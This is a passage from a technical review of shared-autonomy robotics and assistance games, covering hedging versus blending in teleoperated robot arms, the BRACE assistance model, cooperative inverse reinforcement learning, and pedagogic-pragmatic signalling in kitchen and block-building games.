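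Some of this gap may come from the particular blending system, if it again measured confidence by closeness to a target. A system that used the belief itself might have started helping earlier, once the user began to move toward one bite. It still couldn't have helped turn the fork, because no predictor can identify the bite from a motion that all bites require.

Hedging led to more successful attempts than direct control (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498, barely significant), and it was faster than both. Blending was neither faster nor more successful than direct control. Full autonomy was the fastest, but several people disliked having no say in what they ate, and one complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

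Users again felt less in control with hedging than with blending, but this time they ranked hedging higher (p = 0.006). Javdani and colleagues don't think the difficulty of the task fully explains the change. In the grasping study, the blending arm turned the hand at the end of the reach, when confidence in its prediction was high, but in the feeding study the turning came first. People seem more willing to give up control for help with a part of the task they find tedious.

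Hedging and blending were the only two methods whose ranks differed significantly, so the ranking isn't evidence that people preferred hedging to steering the arm themselves. On average, participants ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy. They had practised with the joystick for only five minutes and didn't depend on the arm for meals, so daily users might weigh effort and control differently.

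### Stamping boxes while someone else ties the ribbons

In the third study, the person and the robot acted separately instead of sharing control of one arm. They sat on opposite sides of a table with four boxes. The person had to tie a ribbon around each box, and the robot, a two-armed machine called HERB, had to stamp each one. They could work in any order but couldn't work on the same box at the same time.

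The robot had to predict which box the person would work on and choose a different one. Here too, it could act before it was confident in its prediction. If the person's hand was moving toward two neighbouring boxes, the robot could start on either of the others. Javdani and colleagues compared the hedging robot with a predict-then-act robot, which chose a box once one prediction reached 50% and then ignored any change in the person's actions. They also tested a robot that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The researchers recruited 28 people and analyzed data from 26.

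| Method | Robot's working time | Total time | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| Predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| Hedging | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. Hedging avoided collisions altogether, and people waited less than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62). But hedging took significantly longer overall than either of the other methods.

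The extra time may have little to do with hedging. The other two robots used an optimized motion planner, while the hedging robot followed the simple cost function and kept adjusting its path. The robots therefore differed in how they moved as well as in how they dealt with uncertainty. People's ratings depended on whether they had experienced a collision and showed no separate effect of the method. A faster version of the hedging robot might have earned better ratings, but the experiment didn't test one.

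The hedging robot could respond when a person moved on to another box, whereas the arm in the first two studies assumed one fixed goal for each reach. Under that assumption, old evidence keeps its full weight. In the example with two cups, a user who switches to cup B after three leftward pushes has to push right three times before the belief in cup A drops below one half.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users switch goals. Twelve people used a robot arm to grasp one of three pieces of stationery, and in some trials a sound told them to change to another object. The baseline assistant combined both designs described above. It averaged the motions for all goals according to each goal's estimated probability, then gave the result more weight when one goal was clearly the most likely. People finished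 sooner with this assistance than without it, but their commands didn't agree with the robot's any better. When they had to go back and forth between two objects, the agreement was worse than with no assistance.

Chen and colleagues then made the arm easier to move in the direction the robot had inferred and harder to move in others, so that users could feel what the robot was about to do. Disagreement fell, and ten of the twelve users preferred this version. Part of the problem was that users couldn't tell which goal the robot was helping with, and a better average over goals wouldn't have fixed that.

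### The fork that kept returning to the wrong place

In the feeding study, a camera on the robot's wrist recorded the position of each bite before the user took over, sometimes slightly wrongly. Some users managed to correct the fork by hand, which may be why hedging had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy, though the difference wasn't significant. But Javdani and colleagues report that the arm kept moving the fork back to the wrong location while the user tried to correct it.

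This behavior follows from the cost function. Close to a target, the robot's pull grows with the distance from the recorded position, like a spring attached to that point. The user had to keep pushing against this pull to hold the fork over the real bite. If the user let go, the fork moved back.

Bayesian updating couldn't solve the problem either, because the program's list of goals contained only the recorded positions. A corrective push could shift probability from one recorded bite to another, but never to the food's actual position. The program also treated staying close to a target as evidence for that target. A user who held the fork just beside the recorded position would therefore have made the program more certain of that bite, probably correctly, without correcting its position. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such situations and reducing the assistance, which their method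 was not designed to do.

The incident shows a limit of relying on hedging to make a robot defer to its user. A robot that averages over goals is cautious only about the goals on its list. Once it assigns nearly all the probability to one goal, it follows almost the same plan as it would for that goal alone, including any error in that plan.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger version of this problem. The system uses a vision-language model to infer which task the user is attempting and a second neural network to generate the arm's motion for that task. Twelve people moved and stacked small objects with four kinds of control.

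| How the robot's share of control was set | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 83% |
| Always half | 10% |
| By confidence in the user's intent | 44% |
| By confidence in the intent and in the robot's own motion | 92% |

Giving the robot more control as it became surer of the intent nearly halved the success rate compared with no assistance. The robot often identified the task but couldn't carry it out reliably, particularly with objects that hadn't appeared in its training. All participants used manual control first, so practice may have improved their results with the later methods. That makes the poor result for intent confidence more striking and the 92% result slightly less striking.

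To estimate the robot's ability, Du and colleagues generate several motions for the same situation and check how closely they agree and how smooth they are. This detects when the robot is unsure how to move, but it would probably miss a misplaced bite, because all the motions could agree on the same wrong spot. Their rule also reduces the robot's share of control when its command conflicts with the user's, but only slightly when confidence in both the motion and the intent is high. With the settings they give, full confidence in the motion and a probability of 0.95 for the intent, the robot has 94% of the control. If the user pushes in exactly the opposite direction, it keeps 85%.

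### Whether uncertainty calls for less help

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) argue in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and they recommend minimal assistance while the user's intent is ambiguous. This seems to contradict the feeding study, where help was most valuable when the robot had the least information about which bite the user wanted.

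Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of assistance. In the BRACE system, the arm or cursor moves at (1 − γ)h + γw, where h is the user's command, w is the command of an expert program and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Assistance there means γ, the share of control that the user gives up. The hedging arm keeps the user's command at full strength and adds a motion that changes with the robot's belief about which object the user wants.

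Their proof compares how much the user would gain from a slightly higher γ under each possible goal. Call this gain ΔU_g, and the true goal g*. The best γ rises with certainty if

ΔU_g* > (1/|G|) Σ_g ΔU_g

where |G| is the number of goals. In words, extra help must be worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. Farhadi and colleagues assume that this holds for any sensibly designed system.

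The assumption fails when all goals gain equally from help. Turning the fork down was equally useful for all three bites, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and uncertainty has no effect on the best γ. When both goals are ahead of the hand, the inequality barely holds, because a step directly toward the true goal gains 1.00 on that goal and 0.96 on average over both. When the goals are on opposite sides of the hand, the step gains 1 on the true goal and loses 1 on the other, for an average of zero. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is then more than twenty times as large, and the advice to help less when uncertain makes good sense.

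The proof also wrongly scores each goal as if the robot would carry out the expert's command for that particular goal, when a robot that doesn't know the goal has to choose one command for all of them. If the expert's command is always the best one for its goal, the formula gives the robot full control however uncertain it is about the goal. Assistance falls as uncertainty rises only if the formula also includes either the harm that a motion toward one goal does to the others or a penalty for taking control from the user.

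The reward BRACE learns from penalizes taking control. It subtracts 1.5γ² for intervening anywhere and another 1.5γ for helping early, when far from any target. Near the predicted target, it adds 2.5γ times the probability of the most likely goal. Taken alone, these terms favor no assistance far from any target and, near the predicted one, a γ of about 0.83 times that probability, or 0.75 when the probability is 0.9. The reward also depends on progress and collisions, so these terms don't fully determine γ.

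In a test with twelve people steering a cursor around obstacles, the assistance level γ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and 0.74 once the goal was clearer. Farhadi and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, but the rise in γ can't show that uncertainty alone makes less help optimal. The reward already discourages early help, and the cursor usually gets closer to its target as the goal becomes clearer.

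In the cursor task, people reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, compared with 72.1% unassisted and 92.5% with the better of the two competing assistants. Neither competitor used hindsight optimization, and the later robot-arm tests used simulated users, so the experiments don't show whether BRACE would beat a hedging arm. The cursor task also had no equivalent of turning the fork.

The two approaches agree that the robot should choose how to help using its full belief about the user's goal, rather than the most likely goal alone. Farhadi and colleagues also prove that choosing γ this way does at least as well on average. The advantage grows with the square of the differences between the levels of help the goals require, and disappears when all goals require the same level. When the researchers replaced BRACE's belief with equal probabilities for all goals, its success rate dropped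 by 7.4% and its completion time rose by 26.9%.

Penalizing early help may still be right for some tasks. In the grasping study, users could easily move the hand toward the objects themselves, and they tended to prefer the system that left them alone until the end. In the feeding study, early help spared users the mode switches, and they ranked it higher even though they felt less in control. The penalty should therefore depend on what the user would otherwise have to do, which a fixed penalty for distance from the target can't take into account.

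The best level of assistance can also change within a single reach. In the example with both goals ahead, if the robot's belief stays at even odds, its pull has a strength of 0.98 at the start, 0.71 at (8, 0) and zero at (10, 0), where the hand is directly between the objects. If the user then pushes toward one of them, the pull grows again. In the feeding study, the robot's contribution relative to the user's was largest early and declined as users began to steer toward their bite. A controller that always waited for certainty would have left users to turn the fork themselves.

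## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and teleoperation as a special case of it

The feeding arm's program assumed that its user would steer the same way with or without help. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had proposed a model without this assumption, in which the human is a second player who can choose an action partly to inform the robot. They offered the model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, as a formal definition of the alignment problem. The teleoperated arm, like the hidden-goal MDP, is a special case of an assistance game.

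### Serving a desire without sharing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward someone is pursuing from what they do. A simple plan for alignment would be to let a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this plan. The first is that a robot that watched someone get coffee every morning and adopted their reward would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. Cooperative IRL (CIRL) therefore gives the robot a fixed objective, which is to maximize the human's reward, and only the robot's estimate of that reward changes as it learns.

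IRL also assumes that people act as if they were alone. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach the robot. Someone who wanted it to learn would show it where the spare coffee is and explain what happens to a pot left on the heat, and the robot might ask what the steam button does. Standard IRL doesn't account for this teaching or for the robot's questions.

A CIRL game is the tuple

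M = ⟨ S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

where H is the human and R, as a subscript, is the robot. At the start, chance draws a state and a reward parameter θ from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step they both see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see what the other did. Either policy may depend on the whole history, and the human's may also depend on θ. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which γ discounts later ones.

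Because the human and the robot share a payoff, both gain when the robot learns, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for teaching or for asking. Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own, while the players in a CIRL game differ only in what they know. The model assumes that engineers can build a robot with this payoff but doesn't specify how.

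### Teleoperation, part by part

The model that Javdani and colleagues used for the robot arm fits the tuple closely.

| Part of the game | Meaning | In teleoperation |
|---|---|---|
| S | States that both players see | Position of the hand and the objects, x |
| A_H | The human's actions | Joystick inputs, u |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Motion the program adds, a |
| T | Probability of each next state | How the hand moves under u and a together |
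| Θ | Possible reward parameters | The possible goals, g |
| R | The shared reward | The cost C_g(x, u, a), with its sign reversed |
| P₀ | Starting state and prior over θ | Starting position and prior over goals |
| γ | Discount on later rewards | 1, since later costs count in full |

In the general game both players move at once, whereas the arm's program receives the push before it responds. This slight difference in timing disappears if the players take turns and the state includes the latest push.

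The shared payoff is a cost function that Javdani and colleagues wrote for the user, and the robot is uncertain only about which object the user wants. Some people in the grasping study disliked the path the arm took, but the robot could not have learned this preference because no value of θ represents it. An assistance game can account for a user's unknown preference only if the designer has included it in Θ.

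What makes teleoperation a special case is its treatment of the user. Javdani and colleagues fix the user's policy in advance, as a function π_H(u | x, g) that doesn't depend on what the robot does or plans to do. In the notation of the game, the chance of seeing a human action and a new state is then

P(s′, a_H | s, a_R, θ) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the robot's strategy, so the human is now part of the environment and the robot is the only decision-maker left. The robot again faces a POMDP in which only the goal, θ, is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an assistance POMDP and credit the general result to Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020). They also count the 2015 robot arm among the earlier small assistance games.

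Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between their model, in which the human has a reason to teach, and the hidden-goal MDP, in which the human is part of the environment. Suppose a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction from the hand. In their model, a user who wants the cup might briefly steer further to the cup's side than necessary, losing a little time, so that the robot can infer the goal and help sooner.

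### Why the robot's belief is enough

Once both players can adapt, the problem looks much harder. In general, finding the best policies for cooperating agents who each see different things means solving a decentralized POMDP, which is NEXP-complete. Provably, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and known methods take doubly exponential time. Each agent has to consider what the others have seen, what they think it has seen, and so on.

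A CIRL game is easier to solve because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule that lists one action for each possible θ. The human looks up the action for the true θ and takes it. The coordinator sees this action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

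With two cups, for example, the coordinator could use the rule "push left for A, right for B". One push would then take the belief from 0.5 to certainty, whereas a push from the noisy user in the earlier example took it only to 0.73. The rule "push forward for either" would leave it at 0.5. The coordinator therefore chooses both how much the next push will reveal and where it will move the hand.

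The coordinator is a single agent facing a POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It can reproduce any pair of policies, and the two players can carry out any plan it makes, so the coordinator's best plan gives the best pair. In any POMDP, the best action depends only on the current belief. The coordinator and the robot observe the same things, so they hold the same belief. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, plus θ itself for the human.

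*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that, given the human's policy, either player can compute the robot's belief from the shared prior and the history, so the human can use that belief when choosing an action. This also avoids an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further by making the modelled human's action depend only on the state and the goal, which means this human can't stop explaining the goal once the robot has understood it.

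### Making one of each to inform the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to show the human's incentive to teach. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is at first equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The human makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips on its own.

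With no demonstration, the robot should hedge by choosing 50 of each item. That is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of one item is worth 45 on average. This follows from the paper's general result that once the robot can learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that would be best if θ equalled its average under the robot's belief.

In what the paper calls an expert demonstration, the human picks the option with the highest immediate reward, which is two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this responds to two staples with 90 staples, to one of each with 50 of each, and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, so the human is effectively choosing between three totals.

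| Human makes | Robot makes | Total | Worth to the human | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92, and better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92. So the human does best to make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, this demonstration is worth 0.02 less than two staples, but it raises the value of the robot's batch by 4.1.

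The human teaches the robot only when the resulting gain exceeds the value lost by demonstrating. At θ = 0.445, a fully informed robot would make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 49.95. The demonstration that would lead the robot to do this loses 0.11 in value and gains only 0.05, so the human doesn't give it.

The robot's responses are still the best after the human starts teaching, so neither player has a reason to change. This proves that acting as an expert can be the wrong response to a robot that expects an expert. In this game, however, teaching adds only about 0.27 to the total worth of 69 that expert demonstrations produce, averaged over all values of θ.

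### Showing a robot more than the best spot

The gain was much larger in a simulated navigation task. The map was a grid with three or ten known landmarks, each with a weight that raised or lowered the reward of the squares around it. The human knew the weights and steered for the first half of the game while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and collected reward alone, using weights it had inferred with a standard IRL method.

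An expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, from which the robot learned where that square was and little else. The teaching human chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖ φ_θ − φ(τ) ‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, and φ_θ is the average the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward the human collects along the way. The second penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about θ, and η sets the balance between the two terms. In the paper's illustrated example, this human visited both areas of high reward.

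Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, and teaching did significantly better on every measure. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that teaching cut average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with three landmarks and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. With ten landmarks, the error in the inferred weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot learned to act well even though its estimates of the weights were still poor.

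The robot also has to assume the right amount of human error. With β = 0 it learns nothing, but if it assumes the human is perfect, many different weights predict the same path, so the human can't show it which is right. Regret was lowest at an intermediate β.

The human in the experiment was simulated and knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which few users of a real robot could work out. The experiment therefore shows how much a good teacher could achieve with a robot that runs ordinary IRL, but not how well people teach.

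### Planning without listing every human strategy

The coordinator's problem is hard because it has so many choices at each step. It must pick one of |A_R| robot actions and one of |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules. In a kitchen game where each player can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing, two recipes give 4 × 4² = 64 combinations, and six give 4 × 4⁶ = 16,384.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the decision rules from this count in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A standard POMDP planner works backward from the last step, building conditional plans. Each plan consists of a robot action a_R to take now and a further plan v(a_H) for every action a_H the human might take next. The planner stores each plan's value in every state under every θ.

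The human knows both the state and θ, so these stored values are all the human needs to compare the available actions. The planner can therefore work out the human's best action as it goes, and it has no need to try every rule. For a plan σ the update is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

The planner now searches over |A_R| actions per step, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds an optimal policy. They timed it on a kitchen game with two ingredients.

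| Recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast. With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The update also helped approximate planners, which solve larger games. Given an hour on a game with five ingredients, one such planner earned nothing with the standard update and the maximum possible with the new one.

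The word "generalized" in the title refers to allowing for human mistakes. The "max" in the formula assumes a human who never makes one, so Malik and colleagues replace it with a weighted average over the human's actions. The weights can follow any rule that depends on how good each action is, including the Boltzmann rule. Unlike in the teleoperation programs, each action's score includes what the robot will do in response.

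The problem remains hard in the worst case. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) point out in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* that even ordinary POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. That paper also derived an earlier update of this kind for Boltzmann-rational humans. Later work on much larger games, such as the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, uses neural networks and does not guarantee an optimal policy.

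### What the kitchen game showed

In one version of the game, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who acts as if alone may make bread for either dish, so after the first step the robot may still not know which dish the human wants. In the CIRL solution, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would be wasteful for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it which dish to make. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the pair based on IRL failed up to half the time.

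Malik and colleagues then tested mismatched players in a game with four recipes. They trained each robot for one kind of human and paired it with every kind. The table shows the share of trials that produced the right dish. "Noisy" humans choose by the Boltzmann rule.

| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, no errors | Expects teaching, noisy | Expects no teaching, no errors | Expects no teaching, noisy |
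|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The human's behavior mattered far more than the robot's expectations. When paired with a human who taught, a robot trained to expect an error-free human who doesn't teach did just as well as robots trained to expect teaching. This is a problem for anyone hoping to get the benefits of CIRL by changing only the robot, because most of the improvement came from the human, whom the designer doesn't control.

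Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which twelve people cooked on a screen with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot. The CIRL robot did significantly better with five recipes, but the two did about equally well with two to four, and the overall difference was only marginal (p = 0.08). Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL robot. Many said they had behaved much the same with both, and one had picked ingredients to rule out wrong recipes quickly. This suggests that some people teach without being asked, but the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught. Ten participants had technical backgrounds, and each task lasted only two steps.

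### When nobody has agreed on a code

All the results about optimal pairs assume that the two players settle on their policies before the human learns θ. A wheelchair user and a robot arm have not coordinated in this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both actors, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think it may help in training people to be better teachers. They left for later research the question of how two independent actors arrive at compatible policies.

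In the kitchen game, both players can follow policies that are optimal with the right partner and still fail together. Suppose there are two steps, and the robot starts with meat. The pair could agree that the human's first move is tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich. They could also agree on bread for soup and nothing for a sandwich. Either code works every time, because at most two units are missing after the first step and the robot then knows which ones. But if a human using the first code wants a sandwich and makes bread, a robot using the second will infer soup and make tomatoes, which ruins the sandwich.

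Two players can also get stuck with a poor pair of policies. In Hadfield-Menell's example, the human demonstrates in a place without lava, and the robot must later decide whether to enter a place with lava. Two demonstration routes are equally good. If the human picks between them at random and the robot ignores the choice, neither gains by changing alone. They would do better if one route meant "lava is fine" and the other meant "avoid it", and again either assignment of meanings would work equally well.

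People often settle such questions by choosing the obvious option. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object from a robot. Swapping the colors would work equally well in theory, but hardly anyone would choose it. With a joystick, a push also moves the robot's hand, so someone who pushed toward cup A to ask for cup B would have to undo the motion afterwards. This makes most perverse codes too inefficient to be worth using. Hadfield-Menell finds the greatest danger where actions serve only as signals. In that case, a mismatch between the human's code and the robot's interpretation can make the result arbitrarily bad.

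In practice, most designers avoid the problem by fixing a model of the human and computing the robot's best response to it. Javdani and colleagues did this, as did Laidlaw and colleagues, who used a model trained to imitate human builders. The human and the robot don't have to agree on anything, but the robot's help is only as good as the model. If users start to teach in ways the model doesn't include, the robot may misinterpret their actions.

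*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows that two players can instead learn to coordinate by playing many rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The human computes a good joint plan from past preferences, follows the human's half of it, and rarely changes the plan. The assistant can use any learning method that keeps up well with an occasionally changing target. Over time, their average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

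This answers part of the objection, since nobody programs the two players jointly. But the guarantee still requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant must see the reward after every round, as if the user scored each reach of the arm. The bound on lost reward may also be uninformative for many rounds. With four actions for each player, its main term is about 16T^(3/4) after T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, which exceeds the most the players could earn until T passes 65,000. Real pairs might learn much faster than this worst case, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove their result for human players who compute their moves, whereas a person with a joystick has to find a code by trial and habit.

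## A block-building robot that reads the user's moves as signals

A user and a robot that haven't agreed on a code can still arrive at the same code if both start from what the user would do alone. Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac develop this idea in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026), using tasks in which a single move by the user reveals the goal to the robot and is also an ordinary step in the task. The user in their model is pedagogic, choosing actions partly to reveal the goal. The robot is pragmatic, interpreting the user's actions as chosen for that purpose.

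### Soup, salad and a cook who waits

Fisac and colleagues introduced the underlying model in 2017 with a simulated cooking game. Doing nothing can be a signal in this game, as in the later kitchen game by Malik and colleagues. A person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad, which needs spinach. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, a pragmatic robot infers that they want soup. A literal robot, which assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, does not infer this from the same moves.

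The human follows the Boltzmann rule while taking the robot's response into account, and the robot updates its belief using the same probabilities. Each player's rule depends on the other's, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together. With four recipes and β = 5, the resulting pair made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot paired with a human who ignored the robot's uncertainty. At β = 1, when the human's moves were close to random, the figures were 29% and 24%. Both the human and the robot differed between the two pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the robot's interpretation contributes by itself.

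Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, found a similar advantage when one simulated robot arm taught another to arrange three blocks. A pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner made faster progress than a standard pair, especially when the teacher gave few demonstrations. Neither experiment involved real people. Solving the 2017 model also takes too long for a robot that has to respond while it works.

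### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac avoid the full calculation by stopping after four levels.

| Level | Player | How the player acts |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Human acting alone | Chooses what would serve the goal best if there were no robot |
| R1 | Literal robot | Assumes the user is H0, updates its belief and responds |
| H2 | Pedagogic human | Predicts R1's response to each move and picks the move with the best joint result |
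| R3 | Pragmatic robot | Assumes the user is H2, updates its belief and responds |

The real user works with R3, which simulates the three lower levels, H0, R1 and H2. These three follow the Boltzmann rule, with one rationality parameter for the human (β_H) and another for the robot (β_R). R1, H2 and R3 score each pair of moves as if the robot will know the goal from the next step on, as QMDP does.

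### Two shapes and two blocks to go

In the paper's example, a user and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two four-block Tetris shapes. The robot can't tell from the user's first block which shape the user wants, because both shapes begin the same way. The robot puts the second block on top of the first, which leaves each player with one block. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point.

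| Last two blocks | Score if the user wants the wide shape | Score if the user wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the side | 2 | 0 |
| One at the side, one on top | 0 | 2 |
| Both on top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the user wants the wide shape, and the robot starts with probability b that they do. Someone working alone on the wide shape would always put the next block at the side. Someone working alone on the tall shape would put it at the side or on top with equal probability, because the order makes no difference. When a literal robot sees the user place a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape becomes

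b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A higher β_H can't raise it, because the formula is already for a user who never makes mistakes. At b = 0.2, the ceiling is one third. The robot still considers the tall shape twice as likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. The user gets the wrong shape either way, and this happens whenever b is below one third.

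More generally, suppose a move is one of k equally good moves for the true goal and one of m equally good moves for the only other goal. The ceiling is then

mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

If k and m are equal, the belief doesn't change. This happens when a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction and the user pushes toward both.

The example also leaves out some moves a real user might try. Lazarski and Fisac exclude moves such as placing a block far from the others, which they consider very unlikely under either goal. They say a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and do nothing. Nobody in the example can remove a block, whereas players can in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built. When their assistant made the walls of a house too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest. The ceiling limits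 what a literal robot can learn from one move, so it matters most when the user cannot undo the result.

### How a tie becomes a signal

A pedagogic human has a reason to prefer one way of starting the tall shape. Take b = 0.2 and a literal robot with β_R = 1, which usually gives the better response but sometimes slips. If the user puts a block on top, this robot is certain of the tall shape and correctly adds a block at the side 88% of the time. If the user starts at the side, the robot is less sure and puts its own block on top only 66% of the time. The user can therefore expect these average scores:

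| User's move | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A user who wants the tall shape should now start with the top, and one who wants the wide shape should still choose the side. The pragmatic robot expects this, so if the user never makes mistakes, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape to 1. The robot then completes the wide shape by adding its own block at the side.

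This argument depends on the literal robot's slips. If the robot always gave the better response, then at b = 0.2 the user would get the tall shape after either move. The user would then have no reason to prefer one move over the other, so the choice of move couldn't work as a signal.

Human mistakes weaken the signal, severely so when the robot starts out nearly sure of the wrong shape. In the example above, the pragmatic robot considers the wide shape more likely than not once β_H exceeds about 2.7, and at β_H = 10 it assigns that shape a probability of 0.95. With b = 0.01, the gap between the two ways of starting the tall shape shrinks from 0.44 points to 0.017, and β_H has to reach about 270 before the robot favors the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm uses the limit of a perfectly rational user, so their robot treats a block at the side as proof of the wide shape however erratic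 the actual user is.

### The conditions for settling the goal in one move

The result depends on two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signalling moves, so that no move is best for pedagogic humans with two different goals. Second, after the signal, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac call a game that meets both conditions action-separable. The block game qualifies once the first two blocks are in place, because both signals lead to the full two points.

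Their theorem states that in an action-separable game, an error-free pedagogic human and pragmatic robot are an optimal pair for the rest of the game. In the proof, the user's first move identifies the goal, and the robot then acts with full knowledge of it. Because signalling loses no reward, the pair gets the same reward as a fully informed pair. No pair can do better, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. QMDP's assumption, which is usually too optimistic, is therefore correct in these games.

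The algorithm checks both conditions and finds the signals in time proportional to

|Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|

which is the number of goals times the number of moves open to each player. With ten goals and ten moves each, that comes to 1,000. The coordinator in the original theory of assistance games would have to consider a hundred billion combinations at each step. If a game fails either condition, the algorithm reports this and gives no strategy.

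The first condition limits the number of goals to the number of possible moves, because each goal needs its own signalling move. The Minecraft game has over 20,000 possible moves but more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so a single move can't identify which house the user wants. Lazarski and Fisac leave for later work the case where a move only narrows down the possible goals.

Many useful signals, such as steering wide of a tissue to ask for the cup, fail the second condition. A user can signal without extra effort when there are several equally good ways to do the task. In an example from Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a green and a red block lie close together, with a blue one further away, and the teacher wants the blue and green blocks next to each other. Moving the blue block over would put it near both others and leave the goal unclear, while moving the green block to the blue one takes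 about the same effort and shows which pair matters.

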